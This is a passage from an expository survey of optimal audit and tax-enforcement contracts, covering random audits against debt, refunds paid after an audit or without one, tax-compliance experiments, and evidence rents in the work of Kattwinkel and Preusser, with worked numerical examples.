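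| | Best guess | Version favouring random audits |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an audit, as a share of assets | 3.5% | 10% |
| Probability of bankruptcy | 0.677% | 2.031% |
| Loss from debt, as a share of expected audit costs under debt | 45.8% | 46.3% |
| Loss from debt, as a share of the net return on the project | 0.12% | 0.85% |
| Loss from debt, as a share of assets | 0.010% | 0.072% |

The losses are averages over the ten industries, but the second column leaves out mining because it had no solution at the higher costs. For a firm with $10 million in assets, the average loss is about $1,000 under the best guess and $7,200 in the other version. No industry loses more than 0.12% of its assets in either version.

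Random audits save almost half of what lenders would otherwise spend on auditing, but that spending is small. Lenders have a 0.677% chance of incurring a cost of 3.5% of assets, which averages about 0.024% of assets.

The two contracts can still have quite different terms. For mining, standard debt requires a repayment of 0.428 per unit of assets, and the lender always audits in the three worst cases. The random contract sets the full repayment at 0.430 and allows for audits in the six worst cases, with probabilities that fall from 71% to 3%. In three of those six cases the firm could afford the full repayment. A firm left with 0.723, for instance, pays 0.418 if there is no audit, but if there is one, which has a probability of 2.7%, it pays only the audit's cost of 0.035. Boyd and Smith call this strong contractual debt forgiveness. They concede that real loan contracts don't seem to contain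 such terms, though they note that firms in distress often seek bankruptcy court protection. Despite these differences, the mining firm expects to keep 0.6457 per unit of assets under the random contract and 0.6454 under debt.

Boyd and Smith conclude that standard debt is nearly optimal, and they suggest that this should reassure researchers who rule out random audits to keep their models simple. For corporate loans the conclusion looks sound, since it holds even when the failure rate and the audit cost are both about three times the best guess. The verification model then explains why lenders audit only firms that do badly, but the choice of plain debt over a random contract depends on small enforcement costs that the model leaves out.

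The estimate also depends on what counts as a cost of bankruptcy. Boyd and Smith exclude lost sales and missed investments, partly because they regard these losses as mostly transfers to other firms and partly because weak firms can suffer them without failing. Some studies that include such losses find much higher bankruptcy costs, which would make the savings from random audits larger.

The result also does not carry over to taxation. Auditing with certainty instead of at random loses little in corporate lending because the lender would rarely have to audit. A tax authority that audited every low report would check a large part of the population every year, so random audits could save a substantial share of the revenue, as they do in the three-wealth example.

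## Refunds after an audit and refunds without one

In the best contract for the three-wealth example, agents who own 2 and agents who own 3 both keep a rent. An agent with 2 gets money back only by passing an audit. An agent with 3 pays 2.2 and is never audited, which amounts to advancing 3 and getting 0.8 back without either side having any evidence. Border and Sobel's main theorem explains this difference, and later work has derived formulas for the audit probabilities and refunds from the theorem.

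### Border and Sobel's theorem

Border and Sobel call a contract audit efficient if no other contract raises as much revenue on average while auditing some reports less often and none more often. Besides showing that such a contract audits high reports less often and never leaves an honest agent worse off after an audit, they prove that:

- Agents who report more wealth pay more up front. Two reports can have the same audit probability only if the principal always audits both or never audits either, and all the unaudited reports carry the same payment.
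- For each report, the principal takes the agent's whole wealth up front, or gives everything back after an audit that confirms the report, or never audits the report at all. It may do more than one of these.

The last property comes from an adjustment the principal can make for any report it sometimes audits. It can raise the amount it keeps when there is no audit and lower the amount it keeps after an audit confirms the report, so that an honest agent pays the same on average. Lying becomes less attractive, because a liar pays the higher amount when there is no audit and never gets the lower one, since an audit exposes the lie. The principal should continue until the amount it keeps without an audit reaches the agent's whole wealth or the amount it keeps after a confirming audit reaches zero.

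The three-wealth example shows how refunds without an audit reduce the principal's profit. Under the best contract, an honest agent with 2 is audited with probability one in five and receives a refund of 2 only after an audit, for an average rent of 0.4. If the principal instead refunded 1 after an audit and 0.25 without one, the honest agent would still receive 0.4 on average, half from each refund. But an agent with 3 who reported 2 and escaped the audit would keep 1.25 instead of 1, which would raise the average gain from lying from 0.8 to 1. To keep agents with 3 honest, the principal would have to charge them 2 instead of 2.2, and its profit would fall from 1.10 to 1.05.

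A no-evidence refund therefore costs the principal both the payment to the honest agents who need it and the extra rent to every richer agent whose best lie is the same report. An audit refund costs only the payment, so the principal adds a no-evidence refund only when the audit refund has reached its limit.

Audit refunds also make random audits worthwhile. Border and Sobel show that if the principal takes everything after every audit, even from agents who told the truth, some contract without random audits does as well as any other.

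The advice to make the refund after an audit as large as possible assumes that the agent is risk neutral. An agent who dislikes risk would rather have 0.4 for certain than a one-in-five chance of 2, so a principal who pays in rare, large refunds has to offer more on average. Border and Sobel find that honest agents who are risk averse still do at least as well after an audit as without one, but that the principal should generally avoid seizing everything up front or giving full refunds.

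### From payments to audit probabilities

In an efficient contract that sometimes audits the poorest report, the audit probabilities determine all the payments. Kattwinkel and Preusser instead start from the loss function λ and derive the audit probabilities. They let the surplus take any value in a range, make no assumption about how common each value is, and let the cost of auditing rise in any way with the audit probability.

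In an efficient contract, the principal collects exactly λ(x) on average from an agent with x. It can't collect more, because the agent would lie. If it collected less, it could cut this agent's refund without causing anyone to lie, since a smaller refund doesn't make any report more attractive to others.

An agent with x who advances only y loses all of x if audited and y − r(y) otherwise. The expected loss from this lie is therefore a straight line in x, with slope equal to the audit probability a(y). Each possible lie has its own line, and the loss function λ(x) is the height of the lowest line at x. It rises with x but never gets steeper, so it is concave. It starts at the poorest type's whole surplus and never exceeds x. Kattwinkel and Preusser show that every function with these properties is the loss function of some efficient contract.

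The audit probability has to satisfy two conditions. One of them is the rule from the random-audit contracts, which deters every richer agent when there is no refund without evidence. It requires a(y) to be at least

α(y) = the supremum, over all x above y, of (λ(x) − y) / (x − y)

The supremum is the largest value the fraction takes, or the value it approaches if there is no largest one. If the supremum is negative, α(y) is zero. A no-evidence refund only makes lying more attractive, so the principal can never audit less often than α(y).

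The other condition comes from the limit on the audit refund. Suppose this refund is at its maximum, y + τ, where τ is the principal's private funds. An honest agent who owns y and a liar who owns x both advance y. Without an audit, each loses y − r(y). With an audit, the honest agent gets back y + τ, a gain of τ, while the liar loses x. An audit therefore leaves the liar x + τ worse off than the honest agent, and it happens with probability a(y).

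The honest agent pays λ(y) on average, so the liar's expected loss is λ(y) + a(y)(x + τ). This has to be at least λ(x), which requires a(y) to be at least

β(y) = the supremum, over all x above y, of (λ(x) − λ(y)) / (x + τ)

If the audit refund is below its maximum, more of the honest agent's rent has to come from the no-evidence refund, and the liar loses less. So β(y) is also a lower limit on the audit probability in every case. Kattwinkel and Preusser show that the principal can always find suitable refunds if the audit probability meets both limits. An efficient contract uses the lowest such probability, which is the larger of α(y) and β(y). Both are zero for the richest type.

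### Checking the formulas on the three-wealth example

The best contract without private funds has the loss function λ = (1, 1.6, 2.2), for which α is 0.6 after a report of 1 and 0.2 after a report of 2. For a report of 1, the fractions for β are 0.6/2 and 1.2/3, so β is 0.4. The principal therefore audits a report of 1 with probability 0.6, the larger of α and β.

For a report of 2, β is (2.2 − 1.6)/3 = 0.2, the same as α. An audit probability of 0.2 is just high enough both to deter the agent with 3 and to provide the honest agent's rent through the audit refund.

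The values of α and β differ if the principal charges less. Suppose it collects 1, 1.5 and 2 on average from agents with 1, 2 and 3. If it gives no refund without evidence, an agent with 3 gains nothing by advancing 2, so α is zero. But an honest agent with 2 must still keep 0.5 on average, because it could get that much by reporting 1. Here β is (2 − 1.5)/3, or one sixth. With that probability the principal audits the report and returns 2, which gives the agent a third on average. The remaining sixth comes from a refund of 0.2 when there is no evidence.

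These audits serve only to deliver the refund, so private funds of 10 would cut their probability to 0.5/13, or about one in every 26 reports of 2.

### Why α governs low types and β high types

An audit probability of α(y) is enough as long as the audit refund can carry the whole rent. The agent has to keep y − λ(y), and the largest average audit refund is α(y)(y + τ). Dividing both by y gives the two shares to compare:

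- The rent takes up a share 1 − λ(y)/y of the surplus. This share rises with y, because λ is concave and starts at the poorest type's whole surplus.
- The largest average audit refund is a share α(y)(1 + τ/y) of the surplus. This share falls with y, because richer reports need fewer audits to deter liars and because private funds are smaller relative to a large surplus.

Poor agents need little rent and face frequent audits, so the audit refund is enough for them. Richer agents need more rent and face fewer audits. Since the required share rises while the available share falls, the contract can switch from α to β only once. Above the switch, the principal audits more often than deterrence alone requires, pays the largest possible audit refund, and covers the rest of the rent with a no-evidence refund.

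Suppose the surplus can be anything from 1 to 3, the principal has no private funds, and λ(x) = x − (x − 1)²/4. The principal then takes everything from an agent whose surplus is 1, an average of 1.75 from an agent whose surplus is 2, and an average of 2 from an agent whose surplus is 3. For this loss function, α(y) is 2 − y up to a surplus of 2 and zero above it, while β(y) = (3 − √(6y − y²))/2. The two are equal at a surplus of about 1.89.

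| Surplus | Rent | α | β | Audit probability | Audit refund | No-evidence refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0 | none |
| 1.5 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 1.75 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 2 | 0.09 |
| 2.5 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 2.5 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none | 1 |

The audit refund grows quickly as audits become rarer and reaches its limit at the switch. With private funds of 10, the switch would move up to about 1.98, and the principal would audit 1.9% of reports of 2 instead of 8.6%. The principal would still pay the richest agent's rent of 1 entirely without evidence, because an efficient contract never audits the highest report.

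### Marginal rates and the shape of the tax

Chander and Wilde (1998), in *A General Characterization of Optimal Income Tax Enforcement*, had already studied the problem with a continuum of incomes. They found that, for a variety of goals the tax authority might have, the best tax schedule rises with income and is concave, and the marginal tax rates (the share taken of one extra unit of income) determine the audit probabilities.

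The straight lines behind the loss function connect the marginal rate to the audit probability. If an agent owns a little more and tells the same lie, he loses the extra amount only if he is audited. The loss from lying, and with it the amount the principal can collect, therefore rises at a rate equal to the audit probability of the report that tempts this agent most. In the example, an agent with 2 is most tempted to report 1.5. The principal audits that report half of the time, so the marginal rate at 2 is one half.

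The false reports that most tempt richer agents are higher, and the principal audits higher reports less, so richer agents face lower marginal rates. Average rates fall too. In the example, the principal takes 100% from an agent with 1, 87.5% from an agent with 2 and 67% from an agent with 3. Many governments instead charge higher marginal rates on higher incomes. Chander and Wilde conclude that enforcement creates a trade-off between equity and efficiency. They also find that milder penalties for misreporting make enforcement more expensive.

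### Efficient contracts and tight contracts

Border and Sobel's definition of audit efficiency differs slightly from Kattwinkel and Preusser's definition of efficiency. Suppose the poorest agent owns 1, everyone pays 0.5, and the principal audits nobody. This contract is audit efficient under Border and Sobel's definition because it has no audits to cut. Kattwinkel and Preusser's definition is based on what the principal collects from each type. The contract is inefficient under that definition because the principal could charge everyone 1 without auditing anybody.

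Kattwinkel and Preusser also call a contract tight if no other contract gives the principal at least as much profit (revenue minus audit costs) from every type and makes lying at least as costly for every type, with a strict improvement in one of the two for at least one type.

The three-wealth contract that returned 1 after an audit and 0.25 without one shows the difference between a more efficient contract and a tighter one. It let the principal collect only 2 from an agent with 3. Now suppose the principal gives agents with 2 their whole refund only after a confirming audit, but still charges agents with 3 only 2. Revenue and audits stay the same for every type, so neither contract is more efficient. But an agent with 3 who lies now loses at least 2.2, up from 2, so the new contract is tighter. The principal can use the extra 0.2 to charge agents with 3 more, which raises revenue.

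For every contract there is a tight one that does at least as well on both counts, so a principal seeking the highest profit can consider only tight contracts. Kattwinkel and Preusser prove that every tight contract is also efficient. They use tightness in their longer paper because it also works when the agent can supply proof and audits are no longer the only expense. For that setting, they give an algorithm that improves any contract by testing changes at one type at a time, without knowing how common each type is.

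### When the formulas give debt

With the loss function of a debt contract, α is 1 for every report below the face value y₀, because the principal takes everything from an agent who owns exactly y₀. For reports of y₀ or more, both formulas give zero, because every richer agent pays y₀.

When the surplus can take any value in a range, only debt avoids random audits. This follows from the straight lines behind the loss function. If the principal audits each report either always or never, each lie costs the agent either the whole surplus or a fixed amount. The cheapest lie then costs the smaller of the surplus and some constant, which is the loss function of a debt contract.

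When there are gaps between the possible surpluses, the lender can make some use of random audits even with a flat repayment. For the borrower who has either 0.4 or 1 and owes 0.9, α is (0.9 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4) = 5/6, so the lender needs to audit five times in six.

### Experiments that pay people for verified honesty

Tax authorities rarely reward people whom an audit has found honest, so most of the evidence comes from the laboratory. Fatas, Nosenzo and colleagues, in *A Self-Funding Reward Mechanism for Tax Compliance*, come close to comparing an audit refund with a no-evidence refund. They put 162 students at a British university into groups of nine. Each student could keep £10 or pay it as a tax, although the instructions did not mention taxes. In some rounds each payment gave every group member £2, and in others it gave them nothing. A computer then picked three group members to audit,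 and any of them who had kept the money paid a fine of £0, £3 or £6.

The groups differed in who received the fines. In the untargeted version, everyone who had not been caught shared the money, including those who had not been audited. In the targeted version, it went only to people whom the audit had found honest, if there were any. A symbolic version worked like the untargeted one but added 5 pence for each person who passed an audit.

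When tax payments benefited the group, the targeted version raised the share of students who paid by about 11 percentage points over the untargeted one (standard error about 6 points). Raising the fine by roughly £2.50 had a similar effect, but the 5 pence made no difference. When tax payments benefited nobody, targeting had no effect.

The main result is in the direction the theory predicts, but incentives explain only part of it. Students in the targeted version also paid more often when the fine was zero and there was no money to hand out. They expected more of the other students to pay, and when Fatas and colleagues controlled for these expectations, the estimated effect fell to 10 points and narrowly lost statistical significance.

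The rewards were also too small for the theory to predict any honesty. The case most favourable to paying has a fine of £6, a benefit of £2 to each member and eight other students who all keep their money. Even in that case, a student who pays is on average about £2 worse off than one who doesn't in the targeted version, and about £5.40 worse off in the untargeted one. A selfish, risk-neutral student would therefore keep the money in both. An efficient contract would set the refund high enough to close this gap.

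If fines fund the refunds, there is no money for refunds when everyone is honest, and the incentive to be honest disappears. In Border and Sobel's contract, the refund comes out of the audited agent's own advance payment, so the principal can pay it even though nobody lies.

Kastlunger, Muehlbacher and colleagues (2011), in *What Goes Around Comes Around*, tested whether rewards work better than fines that provide the same incentive. In each of 60 rounds, 86 students in Trento received 1,000 units of experimental money, owed a tax of 200 and faced a 15% chance of an audit. One group got no reward for passing an audit and was fined three times any tax it was caught evading. A second group earned 200 for passing and was fined twice the evaded tax. A third earned 400 and was fined an amount equal to the evaded tax. In all three groups, evading the whole tax left a student 80 units better off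 on average than paying it.

The average tax paid was 120, 111 and 138, and the differences were not statistically significant. This is roughly what we would expect if people respond to average gains, since the average gain from full evasion was the same in each group. But the rewards changed how people evaded. Students reported everything 36% of the time without a reward, 44% with the smaller reward and 60% with the larger one. Only the increase for the larger reward was significant. Full evasion was about equally common in all three groups.

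The payoffs can also explain this shift. A student who hid only 50 units gained 20 on average without a reward, but lost 2.5 with the smaller reward and 25 with the larger one, because even a small lie forfeits the whole reward. The same is true of the audit refund in an efficient contract.

Kastlunger and colleagues also looked at what students did just after an audit found them honest. In earlier experiments, people tended to evade more at that point, perhaps because they thought a second audit in a row was unlikely. Students without a reward paid an average of 90 in the next round, compared with 132 and 150 for those who had received one. The students' final earnings depended on how they ranked against each other, which may have encouraged some to gamble.

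Three earlier laboratory studies found that rewards raised compliance. James Alm, Betty Jackson and Michael McKee compared four kinds of reward in 1992, and all four worked. In Benno Torgler's 2003 experiment in Costa Rica, everyone paid in full, but the group with rewards had only thirteen people. Cécile Bazart and Michael Pickhardt offered a lottery prize to audited people who had been honest in France and Germany, and the prize raised compliance more among men than among women.

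Julie Collins criticised the 1992 study because its rewards also made honesty more profitable, which made it impossible to isolate any psychological effect. This is not a defect for contract theory, in which the refund is supposed to work by making honesty more profitable. The study's results support that basic mechanism better than the balanced experiment in Trento does. But none of the experiments tests which of the two refunds the principal should use first. Such a test would require agents with different hidden incomes, so that a refund meant for one type could tempt a richer one.

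There is less evidence from outside the laboratory. Torgler, Frey and Feld (2006), in *Rewarding Honest Taxpayers*, proposed field experiments on rewards, and Fatas and colleagues describe two later ones. A reward for paying property tax in Argentina raised compliance, but one for paying a local church tax in Germany had no significant effect overall, because it made honest people pay more and evaders pay less. The theory does not account for evaders paying less, since its agents respond only to money. Both studies offered cash or a lottery prize as an extra incentive to pay, and neither compared refunds after an audit with refunds without one.

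Governments have much more experience with rewards for customers. In São Paulo, shoppers who asked for receipts could win lottery prizes, and Joana Naritomi's 2019 study found that tax revenue from retail rose by about 23% over four years. The IFS, a British research institute, describes a 2025 review by Naritomi and colleagues that covers such programmes in more than 40 countries over 40 years. Most of these programmes aim to make sellers issue receipts. They pay customers for evidence about the seller's income, whereas an audit refund goes to a taxpayer whose own report has passed an audit.

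## Evidence supplied by the agent and the rent it earns

In the contracts so far, only the principal's audit has produced proof. Kattwinkel and Preusser also let the agent obtain it, for example by hiring an accountant. After making the advance payment, the agent chooses the probability e of obtaining conclusive proof and bears a cost c(e), which starts at zero and rises at an increasing rate. The principal cannot observe the agent's effort, so the contract can reward only the proof.

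### Why the agent goes first

If the agent shows proof, the principal knows the true surplus and can make the payments depend on it. An audit would cost money and reveal the same figure, so the principal waits and considers an audit only if the agent shows no proof.

An agent who has hidden part of the surplus never looks for proof, because proof could only expose them. A lie is therefore worth the same to the agent as in the audit-only contracts, except that a(y) is now the probability of an audit when the agent shows no proof.

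Honest agents, however, now face fewer audits than liars would. Suppose the principal audits 40% of the agents who show no proof, and honest agents find proof half the time. An honest agent then has a 20% chance of being audited, while a liar has a 40% chance. The threat of an audit deters lying as much as before, but since everyone is honest, the principal carries out only half as many audits.

### The reward and the rent

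Suppose an honest agent who finds proof receives b more than an honest agent who doesn't. The agent chooses e to make e × b − c(e) as large as possible. A slightly higher probability adds to the expected reward at the rate b and to the cost at the rate c′(e), the slope of the cost function. The agent stops where the two rates are equal, so a principal who wants effort e has to offer b = c′(e). What the agent gains on average, after paying for the effort, is the evidence rent:

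u(e) = e c′(e) − c(e)

If the search cost is c(e) = e⁴, its slope is 4e³, so the principal has to offer a reward of 0.5 to get a success probability of 0.5. The agent collects 0.25 on average, spends 0.0625 on the search and keeps 0.1875.

The agent earns a rent because the reward has to match the cost of the last bit of effort, and the earlier bits cost less. If every bit cost the same, there would be no rent. Raising the probability from 0.50 to 0.51 costs about 0.005, the value of an extra one-in-a-hundred chance of winning 0.5. Raising it from 0.10 to 0.11 earns the same 0.005 but costs less than 0.00005.

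A principal who could observe the effort would pay only 0.0625 for it. A principal who could fine agents for failing to find proof could also avoid paying the rent, because the fine would take back what the agent gains from the reward. Limited liability rules out such a fine when an agent without proof already loses everything.

### Two uses for the same reward

The agent's evidence reduces the need for audits. If k is the amount the principal expects to spend on auditing an agent who shows no proof, the search and the audits together cost c(e) + (1 − e)k on average. Kattwinkel and Preusser call the effort that minimises this sum efficient. At the minimum, c′(e) = k. If the principal always audits an agent who shows no proof, and an audit costs 2, the condition is 4e³ = 2, which gives an effort of about 0.79. The average total cost is then 0.81, compared with 2 when the agent doesn't search.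 The efficient effort depends on the rest of the contract, because a principal who rarely audits saves little when the agent finds proof. With k = 0.5, the efficient effort would be 0.5.

The reward also encourages honesty without encouraging lies. A citizen who owns 100 but advances 60 cannot prove that they own only 60, so the principal can raise the reward for proof after a payment of 60 without making that payment more attractive to anyone richer. Kattwinkel and Preusser call this a targeted incentive. An audit refund is also targeted, unlike a no-evidence refund, but the principal can pay it only by auditing. Honest agents receive the reward for their own evidence in exactly the cases where no audit takes place.

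This targeting depends on what the evidence proves. *A Theory of Dynamic Mechanism Design with Endogenous Information and Hidden Actions* (2026) includes a financing example, without audits or limited liability, in which an entrepreneur reports their type and then makes a hidden choice that affects the chance of earning a bonus. More disclosure strengthens the entrepreneur's incentive to produce, but it also raises the high type's rent. The bonus depends on a good outcome rather than an accurate report, so a productive entrepreneur who claims to be less productive can still earn it.

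### Debt with relief

Under a plain debt contract, agents who default cannot profit by lying, so the principal owes them no information rent. Any evidence rent they earn is an extra expense for the principal.

The agent's rent can still be worth paying. Kattwinkel and Preusser show that a debt contract with a relief clause is optimal if the principal has to audit each report either always or never. An agent who pays the face value is not audited. One who defaults and proves that they held nothing back receives a fixed relief payment. One who defaults without proof is always audited and loses everything.

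The table shows the effects of different amounts of relief when c(e) = e⁴ and an audit costs 2. Relief is the payment for successful proof, and all other figures are averages per defaulting agent.

| Chance of finding proof | Relief | Relief paid on average | Spent on audits | Principal's cost | Agent's effort cost | Evidence rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
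| 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 1.50 | 1.52 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| 0.65 | 1.10 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 1.41 | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| 0.79 | 2.00 | 1.59 | 0.41 | 2.00 | 0.40 | 1.19 |
| 1.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |

The principal's cost is 4e⁴ + 2(1 − e), which is lowest when effort e is 0.5. A relief payment of 0.5 cuts the cost of each default from 2 to 1.25.

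At the efficient effort of 0.79, the principal saves nothing, because the relief has to equal the cost of an audit. The principal pays 2 to the agent if the agent finds proof and 2 to the auditor if not. The agent gets the whole benefit of the cheaper evidence, which is why the principal settles for less than the efficient effort.

The principal also needs enough money to pay the relief. A refund can't exceed the advance payment plus the principal's private funds. An agent who owns almost nothing can pay almost nothing in advance, so if some agents are that poor, the private funds have to be at least 0.5. Kattwinkel and Preusser illustrate the contract with these cost functions but with private funds of 0.2, which would not cover the relief for an agent who owns less than 0.3.

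Cheaper defaults also raise the best face value. Suppose the surplus is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10. With plain debt and an audit cost of 2, the best face value is 8 and the principal makes 3.20 on average. Relief lowers the cost of a default to 1.25, so the principal raises the face value to 8.75 and makes 3.83 on average. The amount lost to audits and searches falls from 1.60 to 0.93 per agent. Agents with a surplus below about 8.19 gain, while richer agents lose up to 0.75 each.

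In this example, the relief clause can leave a poorer agent better off than a richer one. An agent who owns 8.80 pays the face value and keeps 0.05, while one who owns 8.70 defaults and keeps 0.19 on average. The richer agent can't successfully claim to own 8.70, because they couldn't prove it and would fail the audit. But they would gain by destroying 0.10 of their surplus before the contract begins. The model rules this out by holding the surplus fixed. A lender whose borrowers can waste money or try less hard would have to worry about it.

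Kattwinkel and Preusser consider a debt contract that pays a premium to every agent who meets the face value and nothing for evidence. The premium does no good, because these agents can collect it whatever they report above the face value. The economists' algorithm for improving contracts removes the premium and instead gives relief to defaulters who prove their case.

### When the principal owes a rent anyway

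Under random audits, most agents could gain by understating their surplus, so the principal already owes them an information rent. The evidence rent counts towards it. If the principal raises the reward for proof and cuts the agent's other refunds by the same amount on average, the agent is no worse off and has a stronger reason to search.

If the principal owes an agent a rent R, the principal's total cost for that agent is the larger of R and u(e), plus c(e) + (1 − e)k. As long as u(e) is below R, extra effort does not raise the rent the principal pays, and the principal keeps all of the savings on audits. If the principal audits half of the agents who show no proof, at a cost of 4 each, k is again 2.

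| Rent owed | Effort | Evidence rent | Rent paid through other refunds | Principal's cost | Cost without agent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0 | 1.25 | 2.00 |
| 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0 | 1.46 | 2.60 |
| 1.50 | 0.79 | 1.19 | 0.31 | 2.31 | 3.50 |

In the middle row, the evidence rent covers the whole debt. The principal would like more effort, but any increase would again cost it extra rent. In the last row, the principal can afford the efficient effort and still owes 0.31, which an audit refund can cover if the refund has not reached its limit. The agent's evidence saves the principal more where the principal owes more: 0.75 in the first row, 1.14 in the second and 1.19 in the third.

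### When the search takes place

Both uses of the reward depend on timing. The agent has to search after making the advance payment and before the principal audits.

Suppose the two sides meet only twice, once when the agent pays and once in court, where both present their evidence. The principal must prepare its audit without knowing whether the agent will have proof, so the agent's search saves no audits. The reward can still help pay a rent that the principal owes. Kattwinkel and Preusser conjecture that the principal would ask for no evidence from the poorest agents in this case, and an example they compute is consistent with this.

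If agents can search for proof before paying, those who find it will pay in full and collect the reward. Those who fail can no longer earn the reward, so it doesn't discourage them from lying. The evidence still reduces the need for audits, but the principal has to pay the evidence rent on top of whatever it takes to keep the unsuccessful agents honest. Kattwinkel and Preusser conjecture that effort would then stay below the efficient level wherever the principal uses audits.

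They suggest several reasons why an early search may be impossible or useless. A citizen may have to ask the state which documents it accepts, and asking reveals when the search begins. An entrepreneur can't document a year's profits before the year has ended. And if the evidence records the gap between the advance payment and the true surplus, evidence from before the payment will show a payment of zero.

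### The burden of proof in other models

In the surplus problem, the agent searches first and the principal ends up paying for the search. Other models in which the informed side supplies evidence divide the cost differently, mainly because they make different assumptions about who knows what and what the uninformed side can promise.

In the simplest models of disclosure, the informed side proves everything without any reward. If buyers know that a seller has evidence, they take silence as a sign of the worst possible quality, so every seller with better quality reveals it. Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) offers two theories of why managers might still withhold information. In one, investors can't tell whether a silent manager is hiding bad news or has no news.

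Suppose a firm is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100, and its manager knows the value half the time. Investors will pay about 41 for the firm if the manager stays silent, so a manager who knows it is worth less than that will say nothing. Managers with good news must prove it to get a higher price. Managers who don't know the value lose out, because their firms are worth 50 on average but sell for about 41.

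Kattwinkel and Preusser build on this model but let the agent's effort determine the chance of having evidence. An honest agent whose search fails is like Dye's uninformed manager, and the principal can use an audit to tell that agent from a liar.

If both sides know the truth and only a court does not, nobody may need to produce evidence. In *Mechanism Design with Moderate Evidence Cost*, Bull (2008) shows that with two or more fully informed parties, a three-stage procedure can work without anyone presenting evidence in equilibrium, because the possibility of presenting it is enough. This does not work in the surplus problem, where the principal has no knowledge of its own with which to challenge the agent's claim. In *Costly Evidence Production and the Limits of Verifiability*, Bull finds that the cost of evidence can make good outcomes harder to reach in some contracts and easier in others.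 It also affects whether people are willing to enter a contract under which they may later have to prove something.

Competition can shift the cost of evidence to the people who benefit from being believed. *Signaling versus Auditing* (Bester, Lang and Li, 2021) studies a labour market in which workers can signal their productivity through education and firms can pay to test applicants but can't commit to doing so. If tests are expensive, productive workers get an education, less productive workers don't, and firms test nobody. If tests are cheap, at least some productive workers skip education and rely on the tests. When few workers are productive, nobody uses education as a signal.

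The market thus favours the cheaper source of information, but productive workers pay in either case. They pay for education directly, and firms pass on the cost of tests through lower wages. Cheap tests can make less productive workers better off, because productive workers then have more reason to apply for the same jobs. Bester and colleagues also cite Konrad Stahl and Roland Strausz, who found in 2017 that certification is more efficient when the seller buys it than when the buyer does.

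This arrangement would not work for a defaulting agent under a debt contract. A productive worker can pay for proof out of the higher wage the proof brings, but an honest defaulter hands over everything they own, so they will search for proof only if the principal pays for it.

*Costly Evidence and the Value of Commitment* (Preusser, 2022) studies a model without payments. A funding agency decides whether to approve a regional government's project. The government always wants approval, can prove the project's value, and chooses a costly investment that determines how risky that value is. Suppose the project costs 0.5 and is worth 0.4 on average. If the agency approves every project worth at least 0.5, the government will choose an investment that makes the project worth exactly 0.5 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise. The agency then approves most projects but gains nothing, because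 each approved project is worth only what it costs.

If the agency instead commits to a bar of 0.8, and the investment is cheap enough, the government will choose one that yields 0.8 half the time. The agency then gains 0.15 on average. It has to turn down any project worth 0.6 or 0.7, although it would profit from it. When the investment is expensive, the agency may also have to approve some very bad projects, because the government would otherwise not invest. Preusser points out that such a commitment has no value in several earlier models. For example, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2019) show in *Mechanisms with Evidence* that the principal does just as well without commitment in a class of problems where agents already have their evidence. Commitment can matter when the agent has to make an effort, because the principal's promises determine how much effort it makes.

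An agent who does not yet know the truth may run tests that nobody requested and hide the unwelcome results. *When to Request Evidence?* (2026), which lets both sides run tests, finds that this can happen when the principal's policy does not depend on the results. The best policies therefore depend on earlier results. In the surplus problem, the agent knows the answer before searching, so an honest agent has no unwelcome results to hide and a dishonest one has no reason to search.

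## Which instrument pays the rent at each surplus level

A unit of rent costs the principal one unit whether it is paid as a reward for the agent's evidence, an audit refund or a no-evidence refund. But the payments affect search and audit costs differently, so some are cheaper overall.

A reward for evidence is the cheapest way to pay the rent until search effort reaches its efficient level, because it lowers the combined cost of searches and audits. Raising the reward beyond that point increases this cost. An audit refund leaves the cost unchanged, but its size is limited. A no-evidence refund increases the cost because it makes more audits necessary.

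The principal should therefore pay for evidence until effort is efficient, then raise the audit refund to its limit, then pay for more evidence than is efficient, and finally use the no-evidence refund. Kattwinkel and Preusser write in the abstract of their October 2025 revision that the principal "exhausts these instruments in a particular order".

### The five intervals

The main theorem of Kattwinkel and Preusser shows how far down this list the principal goes at each surplus level. In every tight contract where the principal audits at least one report at random, the surpluses whose reports face a random audit form five consecutive, nonempty intervals.

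| Surplus | Incentive constraint | What carries the extra rent | Agent's effort | Effort as the surplus rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | Slack | Nothing, since honesty needs no extra rent | Below efficient | Falls |
| Low | Binds | Evidence rent | Below efficient | Rises |
| Middle | Binds | Audit refund | Efficient | Falls |
| High | Binds | Evidence rent, with the audit refund at its limit | Above efficient | Rises |
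| Very high | Binds | No-evidence refund | Above efficient | Falls |

The audit probability falls through the first four intervals and does not rise in the fifth. The efficient effort falls with it, but the agent's actual effort changes direction four times.

Some tight contracts have an additional interval at the bottom, where the principal audits with certainty and effort is constant, or at the top, where nobody audits or searches. If the principal never audits at random, the five intervals disappear and the contract is a debt contract with relief.

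### Why effort falls and rises

The principal owes the poorest agent nothing for being honest, and agents who own slightly more could gain less by lying than they already earn from the reward for evidence. Any evidence rent is therefore a pure expense, as it is for defaulters under debt with relief. The principal picks the effort e that minimises

u(e) + c(e) + (1 − e)k

where u(e) is the evidence rent, c(e) is the agent's search cost and k is what the principal expects to spend on auditing an agent who shows no proof. As the surplus rises, audits become rarer and k falls, so the principal asks for less effort.

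Within the very low interval, the agent's payoff falls along with the effort as the surplus rises. From the low interval onwards, the payoff rises with the surplus. Some agents would therefore gain by destroying part of their surplus if they could, as under debt with relief.

The agent's potential gain from lying, x − λ(x), grows with the surplus x. It reaches the evidence rent at the start of the low interval, and the incentive constraint binds from there on. The principal must then pay a growing rent, and evidence is the cheapest way to pay it. Effort rises with x to keep u(e) = x − λ(x), until effort reaches the efficient level.

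In the middle interval, the principal keeps effort at the efficient level, which falls as audits become rarer. The total rent rises while the evidence rent shrinks, so the audit refund has to grow quickly to cover the difference. The interval ends when the refund reaches its limit, x + τ.

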